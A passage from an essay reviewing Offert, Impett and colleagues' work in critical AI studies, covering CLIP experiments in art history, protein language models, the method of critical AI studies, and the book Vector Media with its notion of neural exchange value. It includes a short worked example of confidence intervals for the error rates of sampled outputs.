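Leonardo Impett, Offert's partner in the AI Forensics consortium, came to these questions through pose detection. He and the literary scholar Franco Moretti had used it to study recurring gestures that express strong emotion, which the art historian Aby Warburg called *Pathosformeln*.

In *There Is a Digital Art History*, Impett and Offert (2023) answer a 2013 article in which Johanna Drucker asked whether a digital art history existed. Drucker distinguished digital art history from merely digitized art history. Museums had put their pictures online, she argued, but nobody had convincingly shown that digital methods change how scholars understand the objects they study.

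Impett and Offert think that digital art history is now at least on the horizon. They say it has taken this long because pictures have no agreed units comparable to the words and sentences of a text. Earlier systems got around this by recognising objects from a fixed list, but the labels were arbitrary to the network, and it could not recognise anything missing from the list. Impett and Offert class this work as digitized rather than digital art history, since it mostly improves catalogue entries.

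CLIP accepts any phrase, and models of this kind are trained on paintings and drawings as well as photographs. A search for "rhythm" in the Museum of Modern Art's collection returned sheet music, loudspeakers, shapes like sound waves, pictures containing letters of the word, and abstract prints with regular patterns. No list of objects would have connected these results, but the connections come from the model's training, so Impett and Offert argue that nobody can study pictures with CLIP without also studying CLIP. Their argument extends Offert and Bell's notion of perceptual bias from the parts of a network to whole cultural concepts.

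In the first of two experiments that illustrate the argument, Impett and Offert collected 10,000 Google Street View images of Paris at regular intervals and scored each for its similarity to "A photo of Paris". On the resulting map, the centre scored high, especially around landmarks such as the Arc de Triomphe, and the outskirts scored low. The parts most like Los Angeles were on the periphery. The most "dystopian" image showed the inside of a laser tag hall. Since every image was a photo of Paris, the map shows which parts of the city people tend to photograph and caption online.

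The second experiment plotted 1,000 images from the Art Institute of Chicago by their similarity to "naked" on one axis and to "nude" on the other. The art historian Kenneth Clark had distinguished the naked body, which is embarrassed, from the nude, which is confident. John Berger replied that a body becomes a nude when someone looks at it as an object. The two scores rose together along a diagonal. Among the pictures slightly off it, Jules Joseph Lefebvre's reclining *Odalisque* came out as more nude. Classical male statues came out as more naked, although Clark had considered some works in that tradition the finest nudes in art. Alfred Stieglitz's photograph of Georgia O'Keeffe's torso scored highest on both. Impett and Offert infer that how CLIP represents the nude depends on gender and medium, with photography ranking first among media.

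Small deviations from a diagonal are weak evidence, however. Radford and colleagues had shown that CLIP's results change with the wording, and "nude" can also mean a colour of lipstick or tights. Impett and Offert did not repeat the test with other phrases or compare the scores with human judgements, and they offer both experiments only as suggestions. The experiments also fall well short of Drucker's standard. They reveal more about CLIP than about Paris or the nude, and Impett and Offert can answer yes to her question largely because they consider the model itself something art historians should study.

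Impett and Offert acknowledge other views of AI as a tool for the humanities. Sonja Drimmer and Christopher Nygren, in ten "axioms" on art history and AI, warn the discipline against adopting the technology uncritically. The literary scholar Ted Underwood proposes treating neural networks as models of culture rather than of intelligence, which he thinks gives people more reason both to worry about them and to hope. Impett and Offert's position is closer to Underwood's. It also addresses part of Drimmer and Nygren's warning, because a historian who has to examine the model along with the pictures can hardly adopt it uncritically.

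### Proteins and language

A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a three-dimensional shape, which determines what the protein does. DeepMind's AlphaFold, first released in 2020, predicts this shape from the amino acid sequence. Two of its developers, Demis Hassabis and John Jumper, shared in the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. Like ChatGPT, AlphaFold uses a transformer. AI Forensics' *Interpretability and Accountability of AI Systems in the Sciences* says the project chose protein folding as its first scientific case because people had called it the only AI success that was not merely decorative.

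In *Synthesizing Proteins on the Graphics Card* (2024), Offert, Kim and Cai ask whether transformers succeed with proteins because proteins resemble language. Biologists have long made that comparison. In 1974, Barry Robson treated a protein's amino acid sequence and its folded shape as two messages, the second a translation of the first. He relied on Claude Shannon's information theory, which deliberately leaves out meaning, so the comparison to language was weak from the start.

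Offert, Paul Kim and Qiaoyu Cai then follow what a transformer does to its input before the main computation:

1. It splits words into frequent fragments, for example "refactoring" into "re", "factor" and "ing".
2. It replaces each fragment with an embedding, a point in a continuous space.
3. It adds numbers that encode the fragment's position, because the network processes the whole sequence at once and would otherwise lose the order.

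They argue that after these steps the input is no longer discrete in the way language is. Language still has a role because people find it natural to use it to reason about sequences. Scientists write a physical process down as letters, and the transformer immediately converts the letters into continuous numbers. Offert and colleagues call this an "epistemic detour" and suggest that the model finds new knowledge in the gaps between the points.

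Offert and colleagues use Meta's ESM2 as their worked example, not AlphaFold. During training, Meta hid about 15% of the amino acids in each sequence and had the model predict them, much as a language model learns to predict missing words. ESM2 suits their argument because it needs only the sequence. AlphaFold 2 also compares the protein with related sequences, and they note that this approach had so far been more accurate. The most successful system therefore relies less on the analogy with language than ESM2 does.

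The fit is imperfect even for ESM2, which reads one amino acid at a time and so does not split words into fragments. A more basic difficulty is that every computer turns its input into numbers. A recording of a poem is still a recording of language, so continuous vectors may still contain linguistic patterns. Determining whether they do would require examining what the trained network has learned, but the paper examines only how the input is prepared.

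Offert and colleagues' criticism of critical AI studies is more persuasive. Scholars in the field mostly write about models that produce text and pictures, and they often argue by pointing to an output that is visibly wrong. Offert and colleagues call this habit "I know it when I see it", which is also the title of Offert's 2017 paper. Nobody can tell that a predicted protein is wrong by looking at it. A laboratory has to check it, for instance by X-ray crystallography, so Offert and his colleagues want the field to learn from historians of science, who study how instruments and models come to count as sources of knowledge. The criticism also applies to Offert's essay on history, which relies on the reader to see at once what is wrong with a serene Laocoön.

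## The method of critical AI studies and the book Vector Media

Offert extended his complaint about "I know it when I see it" to his whole field in *The Method of Critical AI Studies, A Propaedeutic*, an essay he wrote with Ranjodh Singh Dhaliwal of the University of Basel. They posted it as a preprint in 2024 and revised it in March 2025. Criticizing themselves as well, Offert and Dhaliwal (2025) argue that critical AI studies has taken its methods from older disciplines and still lacks one of its own.

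They describe three faults and call each a "casuistry", meaning a rationalization that relies on a bad generalization or a misapplied theory:

- The benchmark casuistry is judging a probabilistic system by one output.
- The black box casuistry is treating a model as something people can know only through its inputs and outputs.
- The stack casuistry is reasoning as if a fixed algorithm lay beneath every interaction.

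### What one wrong answer shows

Many critiques of AI begin with a prompt and an absurd reply, an approach Offert and Dhaliwal call "humanities red teaming". In ordinary red teaming, an organisation has people attack its systems so that it can repair the weaknesses they find. AI companies constantly repair such weaknesses, so a critique that rests on a particular failure may not last.

Their example is the malformed hands that image generators used to produce, with extra or missing fingers. Even the prompt "A photograph of a perfect human hand with five fingers" could produce extra fingers. The model did not process the prompt as a sentence, so the words meant to prevent the mistake helped to cause it. Critics treated this glitch as important, and one academic project used it in a study of the authenticity of war photographs. Newer generators draw hands correctly, so those critiques now have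 little basis.

A second difficulty is that the same prompt can produce a different answer the next time. If a system errs at a rate *p* and the runs are independent, the probability of exactly *k* errors in *n* runs is:

*P(k) = [n! / (k! (n − k)!)] pᵏ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ*

A 95% confidence interval includes the error rates that fit the observed result reasonably well. It excludes a rate if, were that the true rate, a result at least as high as the observed one, or at least as low, would occur less than 2.5% of the time.

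| Runs | Errors | 95% interval for the error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2.5% to 100% |
| 100 | 5 | 1.6% to 11.3% |
| 100 | 0 | 0% to 3.6% |

A single wrong answer is therefore consistent with a system that is nearly always right and with one that is always wrong. It is even weaker evidence of the error rate if the critic tried twenty prompts and published the worst reply. Five errors in 100 runs of one prompt would put the error rate at roughly 2% to 11%, but only for that prompt and that version of the system.

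Offert and Dhaliwal trace the habit partly to a careless reading of Alan Turing. In his imitation game of 1950, an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of being right after five minutes. Offert and Dhaliwal restate this as the computer winning with a likelihood of 70:30, which reverses the figure, since Turing expected the computer to win at least 30% of the time. An interrogator who guessed would be wrong half the time, so a computer that won 70% of its games would pass for human more often than the actual person.

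The slip does not affect their point that Turing was predicting an average over many games. They also mistakenly cite a 2013 benchmark for big data analytics as the source for BIG-bench, a collection of more than 200 tests for language models. Both errors are minor, but awkward in an essay that asks humanists to engage more closely with technical work.

Sampling also has limits, because some claims aren't about rates. If a medical chatbot recommends a lethal dose once, that harm is possible, however many good answers it gives. As the last row of the table shows, an error rate above 3% is still consistent with a hundred error-free runs, and even a failure that happens once in a million requests happens about a thousand times in a billion. A single output can also expose a mechanism, as the signs in DALL·E 2's pictures exposed OpenAI's hidden keywords. But a single case can't establish how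 the system usually behaves.

Offert had drawn a conclusion of that kind himself. In March 2024 he told Jasinkiewicz Herrador, an exchange student who interviewed him for a journalism course, about a psychology student in his class. She had given ChatGPT a standard test of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think, and ChatGPT had failed. Offert said she had "almost single-handedly disproved" a paper that credited ChatGPT with this ability. One classroom test is a good reason to doubt such a paper, but it falls far short of refuting it.

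### Black boxes, stacks and pipelines

The term "black box" came into critical AI studies from cybernetics, the mid-century science of control and feedback. Offert and Dhaliwal accept that it is hard to tell from a network's weights what it does or what data it was trained on, but they object that a model is rarely a single network and never entirely new. Engineers assemble it from parts whose history can be studied. Critics who look only at prompts and replies end up with what Offert and Dhaliwal call folk theories, which seem to work but have little to do with how the system is built.

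*The Market in the Model* (Salvaggio, 2026) is a good example of the alternative. Eryk Salvaggio, a doctoral researcher at Cambridge, breaks the latent diffusion model, the design behind Stable Diffusion, into its components and asks what problem each one originally solved. The U-Net, which removes noise from the emerging picture, began in 2015 as a tool for biomedical microscopy. The attention mechanism, which links words in the prompt to regions of the image, came from machine translation. Salvaggio notes that even the simplest such model contains at least three networks.

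This kind of history explains why a system has the parts it has but not what its trained weights do, and Salvaggio deliberately leaves the weights aside. In *Vector Theory* (2026), David Berry, a digital humanities scholar at Sussex, takes nearly the opposite view to Offert and Dhaliwal. He holds that people can calculate with the weights but not read them, and that better methods will not make them readable. That seems too pessimistic, since he grants that interpretability researchers have identified some working circuits.

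"Black box" can also refer to secrecy. Impett (2025), in *They are locking the black boxes*, warns that AI systems are becoming more closed. Salvaggio could examine latent diffusion because its developers published the design and weights. A critic of a commercial model often has only the prompt window, so studying inputs and outputs may be the best method available.

The stack casuistry concerns a style of criticism that began in the early 2010s, of which Safiya Noble's book *Algorithms of Oppression* is the most influential example. The critic sees a bad result, such as a page of racist search results, and infers a structural fault in the algorithm. Offert and Dhaliwal do not dispute Noble's conclusion that the problems are structural, but they doubt that one interaction is enough to reach it, because the system may have changed by the next visit. Websites constantly run A/B tests, which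 show different users different versions of the same page.

They propose to think of pipelines instead of stacks. A stack consists of fixed layers, and the critic hopes that removing one will bring down the rest. A pipeline carries data through a series of stages that engineers can reroute or replace, and a current system may combine several models, datasets and databases in one operation. For example, a critic who attributed the pictures that resulted from DALL·E 2's hidden keywords to the model alone would have blamed the wrong stage.

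The change of metaphor helps, but Offert and Dhaliwal go too far when they write that algorithm critique works only for deterministic systems. Researchers can study a changing, probabilistic system by sampling it, as De Rosa Palmini and Cetinić did with generated images of the past.

The essay closes with three recommendations. Scholars should be more open to the technical disciplines. They should develop a humanities form of benchmarking based on close reading, since a literary text is also a complex system with many dependencies. And they should be willing to discuss method at all, without fearing that numbers will destroy the humanities. Offert and Dhaliwal compare today's critics to Jean Paul's schoolmaster Wutz, who is too poor to buy books and so writes them himself from the titles in a fair catalogue. They leave it to others to work out the recommendations, and it remains unclear what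 a benchmark made of close readings would measure.

### AI companies, hype and risk

Offert and Dhaliwal suspect that the idea of AI models as black boxes persists partly because it is useful. They borrow the term "criti-hype" from Lee Vinsel, who studies technology and society, to describe how critics need worrying developments to criticise, while companies use the same worries to make their products seem more powerful. Researchers in explainable AI also benefit, since their tools are needed only if models are mysterious.

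Offert and Dhaliwal suggest that the boldest example of criti-hype may be the Senate testimony of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, which they call "a masterclass on corporate propaganda". Altman told senators in May 2023 that powerful AI could do great harm and that the government should regulate it. Offert and Dhaliwal do not quote or analyse the testimony, and refer only to a podcast interview. Their suspicion about motive is reasonable, but a warning can serve a company's interests and still be correct. Their further complaint, that companies are releasing under-tested systems so quickly that every user has become an unpaid tester, does not depend on a theory of hype.

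In the interview with Jasinkiewicz Herrador, Offert gave his own views on regulation. He agreed that some uses of AI can be dangerous, mentioning policing and face recognition, but said he always tells his students "Ban guns first". He considered guns and economic conditions more urgent. Among the problems of AI itself, he singled out spam, which he predicted would make up 99.5% of the internet. He was not very worried about students cheating, because he thought a five-paragraph essay had never been a good test of what they knew.

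He also said he prefers the term "machine learning" because "AI" suggests consciousness, while the models are "just another layer of computation". In his view, "AI" also encourages people to condemn a technology as a whole. He wants critics of face recognition to connect the harm to a specific cause, such as training photographs that show mostly white men.

These remarks concern the systems of early 2024, and they rank dangers without taking a position on any particular law. Neither the interview nor the essay discusses whether people could lose control of advanced AI. The essay mentions "alignment", the usual name for the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, only in an aside about the "amorphous" way the technology industry uses the word.

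### Vector Media

In *Vector Media*, Impett and Offert follow the advice to study how systems are made. The University of Minnesota Press published the book on 28 April 2026, according to the University of Cambridge. Johanna Drucker, whose question about digital art history Impett and Offert had answered in 2023, wrote the foreword. The book has an introduction and four chapters: "Critical Technical Practice", "Machine Bildwissenschaft", "Vector Media" and "Neural Exchange Value".

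Phil Agre, an AI researcher who turned to social criticism in the 1990s, proposed a "critical technical practice" in which people who build AI should also examine the philosophical assumptions in what they build, since AI is "philosophy underneath". Impett and Offert's talk *Vector Media* (2025), given in Venice a year before the book appeared, applies this idea to current models. They look for the philosophy of AI in a long series of attempts to compress knowledge, from the vector mathematics of the 19th century through computational biology in the 1980s to models that handle both text and pictures, rather than in Turing's game or John Searle's story of a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding the language. Unlike Agre, who addressed builders, Impett and Offert mostly write as historians of what others have built.

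*Bildwissenschaft* is the German study of images of every kind, including scientific and technical ones. Machine *Bildwissenschaft* combines digital art history with critical AI studies. AI Forensics' *Machine Bildwissenschaft* (2025), the programme of a conference that Impett organised that May, describes its subject as how AI systems and histories of seeing shape each other. In Venice, Impett and Offert gave the example of ImageNet, which presents the world as a collection of single, factory-made consumer goods. They locate bias in the logic of representation as well as in a dataset's contents, much as Offert and Bell had done with perceptual bias.

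### From word vectors to all media

The book's central subject is embedding, which Impett and Offert say critical AI studies had not examined before. (Offert's own paper with Phan is at least a partial exception.) The best-known demonstration comes from word2vec, a 2013 program that learns a vector for each word from the words that appear near it. Suppose that two numbers are enough, and that training has produced these vectors:

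- man (1, 1)
- woman (1, 3)
- king (5, 1)
- queen (5, 3)

To solve the analogy that Offert had discussed in 2017, the program subtracts and adds each number separately:

*king − man + woman = (5 − 1 + 1, 1 − 1 + 3) = (5, 3)*

The result is the vector for "queen". In effect, the program has taken the step from "man" to "woman", (0, 2), and repeated it from "king". The abstract of the Venice talk gives the query as "men + king = woman + ?", which reverses the two sexes. With the vectors above, that query leads to (5, −1), which is further from "queen" than "king" is.

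Real vectors have hundreds of entries, and the arithmetic seldom gives the exact vector of a word. If training had put "queen" at (5, 6), the answer (5, 3) would be closer to "king". Programs usually prevent this by excluding the three words in the question from the possible answers.

According to Impett and Offert, engineers came to see this arithmetic as a way to go beyond the training data and put meaning back into the model. They add that computer scientists themselves described this as a post-structuralist turn. Post-structuralists hold that a sign's meaning depends on its shifting relations to other signs. But the arithmetic finds patterns of usage, which can be false or ugly. Berry points out that "Iranian" can easily end up near "terrorism" because of what the media write, and that closeness between vectors does not verify anything.

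Impett and Offert then extend the argument from words to other media. CLIP already gives images and texts comparable vectors, and engineers can do the same with sound. Once all these vectors have the same length and lie in one space, a single formula can compare any two of them, whether they came from a song or a painting. Impett and Offert call this tendency "media collapse", and they use "neural exchange value" for the value a cultural object gains by being comparable with all others in this way.

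This kind of comparison takes a great deal of work to set up. The formula returns a number for any two vectors of equal length, but the number is meaningless if the vectors come from unrelated models. CLIP's numbers are meaningful only because OpenAI trained it on matched pictures and texts. The term "collapse" describes the common format well, but it exaggerates the loss of differences between media. In Impett and Offert's own experiment on the naked and the nude, CLIP's scores depended partly on whether a work was a photograph.

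### Is comparability a kind of value?

The phrase "exchange value" comes from Karl Marx, who asked how a coat can be worth 20 yards of linen when the two have nothing obvious in common. His answer was the labour that goes into both. Impett and Offert found that Geoffrey Hinton, a founder of modern deep learning, had used this passage in his 1977 doctoral thesis on computer vision. Hinton needed a way to weigh competing hypotheses about what a picture shows. Drawing on the book, *Real Abstraction Without Exchange* (Berry, 2026) recounts how Hinton reasoned that hypotheses must also share a property by which they can be scored and traded against each other, and decided that "the obvious candidate is probability".

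The find is remarkable, but it does not fully support Berry's conclusion that the logic of commodity exchange was part of the design of neural networks from the start. Hinton borrowed the form of Marx's argument but replaced labour, the social part of Marx's answer, with probability. Hinton's thesis also concerned the scores of hypotheses rather than embeddings, which are not probabilities.

Embeddings also differ from prices because similarity does not carry over from one pair to the next. If a coat is worth 20 yards of linen, and the linen is worth 10 pounds of tea, then the coat is worth 10 pounds of tea. But suppose three pictures have the vectors (1, 0), (1, 1) and (0, 1). The second has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with each of the others, while the first and third have a similarity of 0. Each good in a market has one price, whereas a picture in a vector space has a separate score for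 each picture it is compared with. Comparing two vectors also doesn't require anyone to give something up, as trading goods does.

Berry recognises that there are no buyers or sellers here, but he sees the resemblance in the operation itself, which sets aside the qualities of unlike things to put them on a common measure. That is a fair description of embedding, but it also describes ordinary weighing, so Berry needs a further argument to get from measurement to value.

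The linguist Ferdinand de Saussure's sense of "value" fits better. He held that a word gets its value from its differences from other words. In *Computation and its Connotations*, deontologistics makes a similar point about word2vec, where the numbers in a vector matter only in relation to those in other vectors. Rotating the whole space changes every coordinate but leaves every comparison the same. Value in this sense doesn't require a market, but it loses most of the economic criticism that Impett and Offert want from the term.

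Researchers differ on how far the comparability extends. As Salvaggio summarises the book, each model treats its own map as the whole world, and no two maps are compatible. However, *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis (2026)* presents evidence that embeddings of different kinds of material share a structure of meaning. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) welcomes embeddings as a common language for research on culture, but concedes that the framework is not unified across models. If the maps do share a structure, people may be able to translate between them, and the claim of incompatibility would be too strong.

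Salvaggio has given the concept its most detailed use so far. He is hardly a detached reader, since he belongs to a Max Planck research group that Impett leads and thanks Impett for comments on the draft. He distinguishes three meanings of "value". A photograph of a dog on an internet forum has social exchange value because people use it to communicate. Inside a model, it has neural exchange value as a position relative to other pictures. Commodity exchange value is the price that the photograph or the finished model would fetch. He thinks copyright campaigns defend commodity exchange value and neglect social exchange value.

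This distinction makes the economic language more useful, because a critic can then ask where one kind of value turns into another. Salvaggio's best example is the LAION collection used to train latent diffusion. Its makers ran web images through CLIP and kept those that matched their captions well, so a similarity score did determine what counted. The filter throws out a family photograph with no caption, even though it is as easy to turn into a vector, and so to compare, as a stock photograph.
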